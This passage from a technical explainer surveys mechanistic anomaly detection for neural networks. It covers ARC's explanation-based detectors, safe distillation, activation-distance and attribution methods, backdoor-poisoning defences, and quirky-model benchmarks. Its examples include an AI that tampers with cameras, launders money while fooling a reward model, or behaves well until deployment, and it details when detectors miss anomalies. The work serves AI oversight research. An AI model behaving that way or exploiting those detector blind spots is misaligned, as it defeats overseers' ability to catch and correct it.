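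ARC's solution is to assume that bad reasons account for at most a small fraction, ε, of the behaviour on the trusted set. Nobody has to know which reasons they are. In the simplest case, there are N separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and only one of them applies at a time. A set S of these reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

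The detector uses a deliberately pessimistic rule, scoring a new input by the smallest fraction of its result that any plausibly good set explains. It flags an input with a low score because the result may be due entirely to reasons other than the good ones.

Suppose that the diamond appears safe in every trusted case, and that the predictor's reasons have these probabilities:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | Score at ε = 0.0001 | Score at ε = 0.001 | Score at ε = 0.1 |
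|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone tries to steal it and fails | 0.0995 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.999 of the behaviour. The set without tampering covers 0.90 + 0.0995 = 0.9995, so it qualifies. It explains nothing about a case of tampering, so tampering scores 0. Any set without failed thefts covers at most 0.9005 and does not qualify, so failed thefts score 1.

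At ε = 0.1, the requirement drops to 0.90. "Nobody tries to steal it" then meets the requirement by itself, so the detector flags every failed theft as well as the tampering. At ε = 0.0001, only the complete set of reasons meets the requirement, so the detector flags nothing.

When reasons are separate like this, the rule amounts to flagging any reason whose share of the behaviour is at most ε, since a set can leave out that reason and still qualify. A suitable ε must therefore be at least the combined share of the bad reasons but smaller than the share of every good one. In this example, any value from 0.0005 up to but not including 0.0995 works. If a bad reason accounts for more of the behaviour than some good reason does, no ε works.

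Ordinary behaviour can cause false alarms if it has many small causes. ARC imagines a billion equally important reasons and an ε of one in a billion. Each reason is then as easy to leave out as tampering, so the rule flags even the most familiar inputs. ARC calls such failures mild and manageable. One could reduce ε, if the trusted set is clean enough, or have the AI produce a range of plans that reflects the usual mixture of reasons, since leaving out one reason in a billion would hardly affect the whole range. ARC is more concerned about good solutions that work for a new reason, and has suggested using a second sensor to recognise them.

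The rule also depends on which sets of reasons it allows. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, where each term corresponds to some mechanism in the network, rather than training a classifier that can label any individual case good or bad. If any set were allowed, one could define a "reason" that covers every input except the new one, x*. This would explain 100% of the behaviour on the trusted set and 0% of the result on x*, so x* would score 0. One could do the same for any other input, and the detector would flag them all. One could also define an arbitrary reason that does cover x*, so neither result would provide information about the network. Dropping the term for b from the variance of f is different because it removes b's contribution on every input at once.

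### A circuit that accepts for two reasons

Neyman illustrates the same idea with a circuit that takes three positive whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if

max(a, b) = max(b, c).

It outputs 1 for (4, 9, 7), because b is the largest number and both sides equal 9. It also outputs 1 for (9, 4, 9), where both sides equal 9 because a and c happen to be the same.

If each number ranges from 1 to 1,000, there are a billion possible triples. The output is 1 only if b is at least as large as both a and c, which is true of 333,833,500 triples, or if a and c are equal and larger than b, which is true of another 499,500. The first condition, the usual one, accounts for about 99.85% of the triples that give 1.

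Let π be the proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever b is at least as large as a and c. Neyman considers a hypothetical estimator, G_good, with all the properties one could want. Given only π, G_good should return 1 for (4, 9, 7) but something close to 0 for (9, 4, 9), because π does not account for the possibility that a and c are equal. The circuit outputs 1 in both cases. The large difference between the output and the estimate for (9, 4, 9) shows that the circuit reached its output in an unusual way.

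Under ARC's rule, π is plausibly good at ε = 0.002 because it leaves out only 0.15% of the behaviour. At ε = 0.001 it leaves out too much, so any plausibly good explanation must include the possibility that a equals c, and the detector accepts (9, 4, 9) as normal.

To apply this to a neural network, Neyman imagines an AI financial assistant, N, and a reward model, R, which checks that N's actions look legal and then rewards it for making a profit. On the trusted inputs, N earns its rewards by trading well. On a new input x*, it might earn the same reward by laundering money and covering its tracks. The explanation now consists of features φ₁ to φₘ, which should lead G_good to a correctly high estimate of N's average reward on the trusted set. The detector then calculates

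G_good(R(x*, N(x*)) | φ₁, …, φₘ).

If the actual reward is high and this estimate is low, whatever normally earns N its reward does not explain the reward on x*.

Neyman also suggests searching for features that still explain the average reward but fail to explain the reward on x*. If there are any, the detector should flag x*. This is close to ARC's minimum over plausibly good explanations and has the same weakness. If the search is too thorough, every input may look anomalous.

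Both ways to get a 1 are easy to see in the small circuit, but nobody knows all the ways a trained network can reach a given output. Finding heuristic arguments is in general as hard as finding proofs. Neyman hopes that networks are an exception because gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, builds them from a random starting point. The same process might learn the explanatory features in parallel.

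### A slow model as the standard

To avoid having to decide what counts as "the same reason", ARC often studies a simpler problem, which Matolcsi calls safe distillation. Developers trust a model, T, but it needs a very long chain of thought to answer each question. They train a smarter model, U, to solve the same tasks much faster, but worry that U will give good answers only until it detects that it is in deployment. An anomaly is then any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give.

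This definition is exact, but checking it directly requires running T. If the developers can run T on only a random 1% of questions, they will soon discover frequent disagreements, but they have a 99% chance of missing a single betrayal. ARC therefore wants a detector that takes no longer to run than U.

Such a detector may be possible in theory. U learned to solve the same problems as T, so parts of its computation might contain enough information to predict T's answer, even when U gives a different one. Matolcsi remembers a vague plan to find those parts by looking for circuits in U that correspond to circuits in T.

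Matolcsi doubts that the two computations will correspond closely enough, and gives chess as an extreme example. T is the minimax algorithm, which examines every possible continuation of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed outcome. This would take exponential time. U is a neural network that plays chess very well. T and U often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine how to match U's activations with parts of T. Without some such connection, it is hard to explain why U and T agree, or to detect when U makes a bad move on purpose.

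One could instead explain their agreement through facts about chess. For example, a player who is a queen ahead usually wins, so both U and T will often prefer a move that captures the opponent's queen. But this is only true of most positions, and nobody would derive it from the definition of minimax. Matolcsi expects the same problem in more realistic cases, such as when the models use search engines or consult people. Any explanation of their agreement would then have to include empirical facts about what those sources contain.

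If he is right, T clearly defines an anomaly but gives little help in detecting one, and the detector still has to learn what is normal from examples. That would also be a problem for the original proposal, because safe distillation is strictly easier than general MAD, and Matolcsi understands that ARC considers solving it necessary for solving the general problem. Safe distillation also omits the case where U gives the same answer as T for a bad reason, since the definition does not count this as an anomaly.

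### ARC's research in 2025 and 2026

When ARC published its proposal, it was spending about a third of its research time on how to detect anomalies given suitable explanations. In 2025 it turned to the more concrete goal of using a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling does.

ARC wants such estimates for very rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions are true, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling outputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

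ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm make estimates as good as those from sampling. If sampling uses N random inputs, the algorithm may take about as long as N runs of the network, and its squared error must be no more than the variance of the output divided by N. ARC requires the same explanation to work, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply state the answer to one of them. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined.

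In this plan, anomaly detection protects the classifier that identifies catastrophes, because a clever model might learn to fool the classifier instead of behaving safely. ARC proposes explaining why the classifier normally reports no catastrophe, and building a detector that flags cases where it does so for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to avoid both catastrophes and flags.

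The clearest results so far are for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. Wu and colleagues built on cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. Besides means and covariances, it can track statistics that describe how a distribution differs from a normal one. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they were better by a factor of more than 100, and their advantage grew as the estimated event became rarer. They also proved that for networks of a fixed depth and sufficient width, their method needs less time than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, and the method scales less well with depth than sampling does.

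Random networks have not learned anything, so these results do not show that the method can explain learned behaviour. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. After the 2026 results, ARC wrote in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that handling trained networks is "clearly essential" for practical use and that it was working on this. One possible approach is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC has also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

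Finding explanations for trained networks may be expensive, so ARC hopes to build each explanation while the network is training, in about the same amount of time. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. However, an ARC staff member conceded in a 2026 overview of its research that ARC does not yet fully understand, in even one non-trivial case, how to identify structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which do not come from a simple mathematical distribution.

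ARC has no working algorithm that explains a large trained network and flags outputs the explanation does not cover. The overview lists MAD as an optional part of the research plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well. Its author writes that nobody has stated the hope behind MAD as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible.

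## Measuring distance from normal activations

Researchers have built many detectors that don't need a formal account of explanations. These detectors fit a statistical model to a network's activations on the trusted set and measure how far each new input's activations lie from it. Johnston and colleagues hypothesize that mechanistic anomalies show up as statistical outliers in the network's behavior. If so, a detector can find the anomalies even though nobody can explain the network. But the hypothesis may be false, since an unusual pathway might produce normal activations. Activations might also be unusual for some other reason, which would cause false alarms.

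### From an input to a score

Building such a detector involves choosing a layer and token position, extracting features there, fitting a model of the trusted set, scoring new inputs against that model, combining scores across layers, and setting a threshold.

The choice of token (word fragment) matters because most statistical models take one fixed-length list of activations per input, not one per token. Researchers often use the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, some probes read the activations there, and others read them at a candidate answer appended to the prompt. Both positions suit questions with one-word answers, but in a long response the unusual computation might happen at a token whose activations nobody recorded.

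The choice of layer also matters, because an early layer may come before the relevant computation and a late one may come after two pathways have converged. If two inputs have exactly the same activations at every position of some layer, the network's computations from that layer onwards are also the same, so later layers can't show that the earlier computations differed.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* proposes training probes to predict an answer and choosing the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as it does at the best layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the earliest layer with at least 0.88. A defender could use this rule because it requires labelled answers but no labelled anomalies. However, the layer that best encodes an answer may not be the one that best reveals how the network reached it.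 EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reported results for the layer with the highest average AUROC at detecting anomalies. This is useful for comparing methods, but a defender would need labelled anomalies to choose a layer that way.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The simplest features are the activations themselves, and a common way to score them is the Mahalanobis distance. One calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations on the trusted set, and gives a new input with activations h the score

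s = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the trusted activations vary little. Suppose that in the vault predictor, one activation tracks whether the camera will show a diamond and another tracks whether the diamond is there. On the trusted set, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the camera usually shows a diamond when there is one. The formula becomes

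s = √((h₁² − 1.8h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.19).

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. But (2, 2) scores √(0.8/0.19), or about 2.1, while (2, −2) scores √(15.2/0.19), or about 8.9. At (2, −2), the camera shows a diamond that is not there. This point scores higher because its combination of activations is unusual, even though each value is fairly ordinary by itself.

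Real networks seldom devote a single activation to a single fact, but one can use the Mahalanobis distance without first finding the two meaningful directions. The distance stays the same if one rotates or stretches the coordinates, as long as no information is lost.

The method works best if the trusted activation vectors roughly follow a multivariate normal distribution and there are enough of them to estimate Σ. For activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the trusted set has fewer examples than dimensions, the examples do not vary in some directions, and Σ has no inverse. In two dimensions, two trusted points lie on a line, and the formula would give any point off that line an infinite score.

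An estimate of Σ is unreliable when there are only slightly more examples than dimensions. Suppose the activations are exactly normally distributed and Σ is estimated from 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The average squared distance of those examples from their mean will be about 4,096, but new examples from the same distribution will average about 22,700, because the estimate fits the original examples too closely. A threshold based on the original scores would flag practically every normal input, so the threshold has to be set on trusted examples that were not used in the fit.

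*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) had these same numbers, 5,000 images per category and 4,096 activations, but some of the images were poisoned, meaning that an attacker had altered them to plant a backdoor. Poisoned images make the covariance harder to estimate, and a reliable estimate in d dimensions then takes on the order of d² examples or more. *SPECTRE* therefore projected the activations onto a smaller number of directions. Using too few may lose the direction that separates the poisoned images, while using too many makes the estimate unreliable, and the paper found that even 60 could be too many.

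Projection can also discard the anomaly. One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors keeps only the directions in which the trusted activations vary. This makes the calculation possible, but a deviation in a completely new direction has no effect on the score.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reduces the number of dimensions in another way. It trains a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer on trusted questions and uses the probes' outputs as features, so a 32-layer network has only 32 features. The Mahalanobis distance can then detect unusual disagreement between layers. If the middle-layer and late-layer probes nearly always agree on trusted questions, a question where the middle ones indicate "true" and the late ones "false" resembles the point (2, −2).

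Even with a perfect estimate of Σ, a small anomaly can be hard to detect when activations have thousands of dimensions. For normally distributed activations in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of five standard deviations in one direction would be obvious if measured along that direction alone, but it adds only 25 to the squared distance on average.

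### Neighbours, reconstructions and densities

A single mean and covariance describe a trusted set poorly when it contains several kinds of input. Suppose the trusted activations, in one dimension, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one kind and 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 for another. Their mean is 61, so a new input at 61 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most normal score possible, even though the nearest trusted example is 39 away.

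The local outlier factor compares a new point with its neighbours instead. For each trusted point p, let D(p) be the distance to its kth-nearest trusted neighbour. The reachability distance from a point a to p is

r(a, p) = max(D(p), distance from a to p).

The local density at a is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from a to its k nearest trusted points. The local outlier factor is the average density at those k points divided by the density at a. A score near 1 means that a is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher score means that it is much less crowded than they are.

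With k = 2, the point 61 scores 2.9, so it now looks unusual. The points 14 and 150 are both 10 away from the nearest trusted example, but 14 scores 7 and 150 scores only 1.3, because a gap of 10 is large compared with the spacing in the tight group near 14 and ordinary for the spread-out group near 150.

The k-nearest-neighbour distance can handle clusters of any number and shape, but the trusted set has to include examples of every kind of normal input. A harmless input of a kind missing from the set is far from the trusted examples, as an anomaly would be. The score also depends on k and on the scale of each activation, since activations with a large variance dominate the distances. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbours can be barely closer than distant points, which makes the choice of neighbours less informative.

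An autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress the trusted activations into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. The score is the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖, where ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Anomalous activations should score higher because they break regularities that the autoencoder learned from the trusted ones.

In the vault example, the best autoencoder that compresses two activations linearly into one number keeps the average of the two and uses it for both. It reconstructs (2, 2) perfectly but turns (2, −2) into (0, 0):

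| Activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 10.3 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of reconstruction error. The point (10, 10) is far outside the trusted range, but it follows the usual pattern, so the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. A larger autoencoder might learn to copy its input so well that it also reconstructs (2, −2).

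A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible function g, which transforms the trusted activations into a simple distribution. One can then calculate the probability density of any new h as

p(h) = q(g(h)) × |det(∂g/∂h)|,

where q is the density of the simple distribution and the determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around h. A low density counts as anomalous.

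Johnston and colleagues tried two scores, the density of the original activations and the Mahalanobis distance after the transformation g, which can rank the same inputs differently. For example, suppose an activation h is always positive and g(h) = ln h turns it into a Laplace distribution with density ½e^(−|z|). The activations 0.135 and 7.39 become −2 and 2, which are equally far from the centre. But the densities of the original activations are about 0.5 and 0.009, because the logarithm stretches the space near zero and squeezes it further out.

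Flows can describe distributions that are far from Gaussian, but they have to learn a complicated function from limited data. Density can also be misleading in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 64 from it. A point exactly at the mean would be very unusual, but it would get the lowest possible anomaly score under both density and Mahalanobis distance.

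### Counting features that never appeared on the trusted set

A sparse autoencoder expands activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a mention of a city.

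Let zⱼ(x) be the value of feature j on input x. Johnston and colleagues count the features that are active on x but were never active on the trusted set:

s(x) = number of j with zⱼ(x) > 0 and zⱼ(xᵢ) = 0 for every trusted xᵢ.

If features 3, 8 and 20 are active on a new input, and the trusted set has examples where 3 and 8 are active but none where 20 is, the score is 1. Another of their scores uses how strongly each feature is active. It is a Mahalanobis distance that treats features as independent, so it needs only one variance per feature instead of a full covariance matrix.

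The count is easy to interpret, but rare features cause false alarms. A feature that is active on 1 input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a trusted set of 1,000. If the autoencoder has 10,000 such features, a normal input will activate about 0.9 unfamiliar ones on average. The method also misses new combinations of familiar features. If features 3 and 8 each appeared on the trusted set but never together, an input that activates both still scores 0.

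It can only count features that the autoencoder has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a case in which autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted data had them. Johnston and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the original language models, before fine-tuning taught those models to use a faulty rule for some questions. The autoencoders may therefore have lacked a feature specific to that rule.

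Sparse autoencoders also lose information. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The size of the reconstruction error, and much of its direction, can be predicted from the original activations, so the error is not just random noise. A count of active features leaves out this error, which may contain parts of the computation that the features don't capture.

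### Using a batch of new inputs

An offline detector can also fit a model to the new inputs. Let p_trusted be a normal distribution fitted to the trusted activations and p_new one fitted to the whole batch of unlabelled activations. The likelihood ratio

s = p_new(h) / p_trusted(h)

is high for activations that are much more typical of the batch than of the trusted set.

Suppose the trusted activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the batch, 80% of inputs follow this distribution, and the other 20% are anomalies with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The whole batch then has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 2.44. The activations 3 and −3 have the same Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean, but the likelihood ratio is about 18 for 3 and only 4 for −3. A deviation toward 3 is more suspicious because the batch contains many inputs near 3.

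Johnston and colleagues also try to separate the two groups. They start with one normal distribution for the trusted data and one for the new data, estimate how likely each new input is to belong to each, refit both distributions, and repeat until the distributions stop changing much. This works best if the batch consists of two groups, each roughly normally distributed.

Another family of offline scores comes from research on poisoned training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) treats the data for one category as a large clean group and a small corrupted one. If the means of the two groups are far enough apart relative to the variance within them, the corrupted examples stand out along the direction in which the combined data vary most. Each example's score is |vᵀh|, where v is this direction and h is the example's activation vector after subtracting the mean.

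Hayase and colleagues found that this often fails because the data tend to vary little along the direction that separates the groups, while unrelated differences between clean images cause much more variance. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling them so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. A variance above 1 in any direction of the combined data is a sign that they include more than clean examples.

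Their quantum entropy score gives more weight to such directions. The name comes from a term in the optimization problem behind the formula and has nothing to do with quantum physics in the network. If h̃ is a whitened example and Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened data, the score is

s = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. At α = 0, every direction has the same weight, so the score is the average squared deviation. As α becomes very large, only the direction with the largest variance affects the score.

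Suppose the whitened data have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 3 and 1. At α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues use, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the mean, but the first scores 8.8 and the second 0.16. This intermediate setting helps when anomalies differ from normal data in a few directions instead of one. In an experiment with 250 poisoned images carrying two kinds of trigger, Hayase and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images. This left 30 poisoned images at α = 4, 69 at α = 0, and 97 when only the top direction counted.

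Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set, so they had to estimate what the clean data looked like and assume that anomalies were rare. The MAD version whitens the new inputs with the trusted set's covariance matrix, so anomalies do not have to be rare, but they do have to resemble one another. EleutherAI points out that if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, each anomaly may be of a new type, and the batch then helps little.

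### What each component contributes to the output

All these scores can be computed from raw activations, but a network may compute things that have no influence on its output. EleutherAI suggests that a model trained to answer in two ways might compute both answers every time and choose between them at the end. Its activations could then look much the same whichever answer it gave.

Attribution features directly measure a component's influence on the output, which is summarized by a number S, such as the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". The influence is how S would change if the component's activation a were replaced by something neutral, which is called ablation. Johnston and colleagues' replacements include the component's average activation.

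Running the network again for every component would be slow, so they estimate the effects with a method known as attribution patching:

ΔS ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a,

where a′ is the replacement and ∂S/∂a is the gradient, which shows how sensitive S is to small changes in a. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all the components at once. The estimated effects form a new list of features, and one can apply the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to this list just as one would to activations.

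Suppose a network computes a correct answer A and a rule-based answer B, and combines them as S = gA + (1 − g)B. On the trusted set, g is always 1 and both answers average 0. On a new question, both answers are 3, so the output is the same whichever one the network uses:

| | A | B | Output S | Effect of ablating A | Effect of ablating B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The network uses A (g = 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
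| The network uses B (g = 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The output and both answers are identical in the two rows, but the effects of ablation show which answer the network used. Attribution therefore comes closer to the definition of a pathway as the part of the computation responsible for the output. The switch g is also an activation, so a detector based on activations could in principle pick up the difference. But g may be only one small signal among thousands, even though it strongly influences the effects of A and B.

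Attribution has its own problems. It relies on the gradient, which is reliable only for small changes. If S = a² and a changes from 3 to 0, the true change in S is −9, but the gradient estimate is −18. Backup pathways can also hide an effect. If a network answers "yes" when at least one of two propositions is true, and both are true, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

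The result also depends on which components one examines. Johnston and colleagues mostly ablated attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. EleutherAI also examined connections between components, comparing prompts that differed only in whether they called for the correct answer or the faulty rule. In several datasets, a connection between the multilayer perceptrons in two late layers seemed to play a large part in switching between the two behaviours, which ablating attention heads alone could not have revealed. This experiment required known anomalies, so it was a test of the idea of attribution, not a detector. Choosing S is also harder for an essay or a computer program than for a yes-or-no question.

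EleutherAI's "probe shift" features combine attribution with probes. They compare how much an ablation changes the network's final output with how much it changes the prediction of a probe at an intermediate layer. If the two normally change together, a gap between the changes suggests that the final output now depends on something else.

Attribution seems to provide different information from activations. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse features, but at only 0.60 with those of an attribution detector. Changing the distance formula therefore affected the results less than switching from activations to attribution.

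### Combining layers and setting a threshold

A detector can score each layer separately and combine the scores, or join the features from all layers into one long list and score that. Scoring layers separately keeps the number of dimensions down but misses unusual relationships between layers. Scoring the joined list can capture those relationships but needs more trusted examples. Both methods work with either activations or attribution features, and EleutherAI tried both joining the features and averaging the scores.

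Flagging an input if any layer looks unusual can cause many false alarms. If each of 32 layers has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 28% of normal inputs will be flagged. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the detector still needs a threshold for the combined score.

One can set this threshold using trusted examples held back from the fit. If 1% of them exceed it, about 1% of normal inputs of the same kind will too. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* warns that setting a threshold may be difficult when the trusted questions are easy and the detector must also accept normal answers to hard ones. Suppose that scores on trusted questions follow a standard normal distribution, and that scores on normal answers to hard questions follow the same distribution shifted up by one standard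 deviation. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on the trusted questions would then flag about 9% of normal answers to hard questions.

EleutherAI saw this kind of shift in questions about whether a city's population exceeded a given number. At a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated normal answers from anomalous ones, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. The hard questions were about smaller cities, so EleutherAI suggests that the second direction may track population size. A distance measure adds up both deviations, without distinguishing the anomaly from what may only be a difference in city size.

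The shift was more extreme in a set of science questions that Johnston and colleagues used. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the test questions. Almost any normal test question therefore had an answer that was very rare among the trusted questions. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such a large shift, but they kept the dataset to test how well detectors would perform under it.

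AUROC can hide part of this problem. If the change of topic raises the scores of normal and anomalous test inputs equally, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen on the trusted set would flag too many normal inputs.

### Active features and active mechanisms

The opposite error occurs when a rare pathway leaves the activations in a normal region. In the vault example, an unwanted process might move both activations from 0 to 2. The resulting point has a Mahalanobis distance of only 2.1, because trusted inputs often vary in that direction. It would also pass a neighbour-based test if enough trusted examples were nearby.

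Better features would not necessarily solve this because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, sparse autoencoders identify active features, not active mechanisms. The features describe only a mechanism's inputs and outputs.

When the adding network answers 801, a feature for "801" may be active in a late layer whether the network added 417 and 384 or retrieved a stored answer. If the autoencoder has no separate feature for the retrieval, every active feature will be familiar. To tell the two mechanisms apart, a researcher would have to trace how the features in earlier layers led to "801", which can be laborious, expensive or dependent on the choice of data. Attribution helps by showing which components mattered for an answer, but a single component may take part in several mechanisms.

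A detector can sometimes be useful even if it can't distinguish mechanisms that cause a behaviour from features that merely recognise it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of deception. The two may be hard to tell apart, but a method that flags both would still catch the deception, along with some innocent cases such as a model reading a story about a liar. However, if a mechanism leaves no distinctive mark on the activations, detecting it requires examining the parameters that implement it.

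## How well distance measures work on models with two known modes

To test whether distance measures detect unusual pathways, researchers need models that can answer in two ways and a record of which way each prompt calls for. Quirky models provide both. They are language models fine-tuned to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. With these models, the measures have worked very well for arithmetic but often no better than guessing for other tasks.

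### Alice and Bob

Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced the design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. If a prompt mentions Alice, the model learns to give the correct answer. If it mentions Bob, the model learns to follow a rule that is wrong in many cases but resembles a mistake someone might make:

| Question | Bob's rule |
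|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if it is east of Greenwich |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Positive, if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a negation word, such as "not" or "never" |
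| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes, if it appears in the accompanying passage |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if it is the true sum with the first digit increased by one |

For 417 + 384, Alice accepts 801 and Bob accepts 901. Both reject 811, so an answer of "false" to 811 does not reveal which rule the model used. Similarly, both say that Paris is in the Northern Hemisphere, but only Bob says that Sydney is.

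Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set of questions separately, producing 96 quirky models. Their detector applies the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes at every layer. They fitted it only to Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. Harder arithmetic questions used larger numbers, and harder questions about cities involved smaller cities.

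The detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 with the best probe types, and at least 0.90 with all seven. It was nearly perfect on most tasks where the models treated Alice and Bob differently. Its weakest results were on science questions, capital cities and book authors, where the models' behaviour differed less. Model size made no significant difference.

### Detecting the name instead of the rule

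The names in the prompts could explain this result more simply than detection of an unusual pathway could. Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector that had never seen "Bob" could therefore get a perfect score by flagging any prompt whose activations showed that the name was not "Alice", without any information about how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues report that probes on activations did pick up on the names.

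A harder version of the test replaced the two characters with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The models learned all 32 during fine-tuning, but the detectors' trusted examples used only four of the Alice-like names. The test questions used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names. Every test question therefore had a name that was not in the trusted examples, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly.

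On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations performed the same or worse with the additional names, and in many cases much worse, on every task except modular addition, in which sums wrap around after reaching 113. Mallen and colleagues' original detector also got significantly worse. EleutherAI had expected the names to affect this detector less, because a good probe for the answer should not depend on who is being asked about. Part of the earlier 0.95 therefore probably came from the name, though the experiments do not show how much.

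The new design only partly removes the problem. The model has to recognise which group a name belongs to in order to choose a rule, and a detector may pick up on this recognition but not the rule. Modular addition on Mistral suggests this can happen. Johnston and colleagues list it as a case where the model failed to learn different behaviour for the two groups, yet detectors still separated the groups almost perfectly.

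### Results on Mistral and Llama

Johnston and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. As in the earlier study, the trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest. In the online setting, where a detector scores each input alone, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. In the offline setting, where a detector can use the whole unlabelled batch, the quantum entropy score averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

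These averages combine very different results. The following table shows the AUROC for each task when the detector combines all layers. The online figures for Mistral come from EleutherAI's first research update, because the later paper gives no combined figures for that detector on individual tasks:

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
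| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
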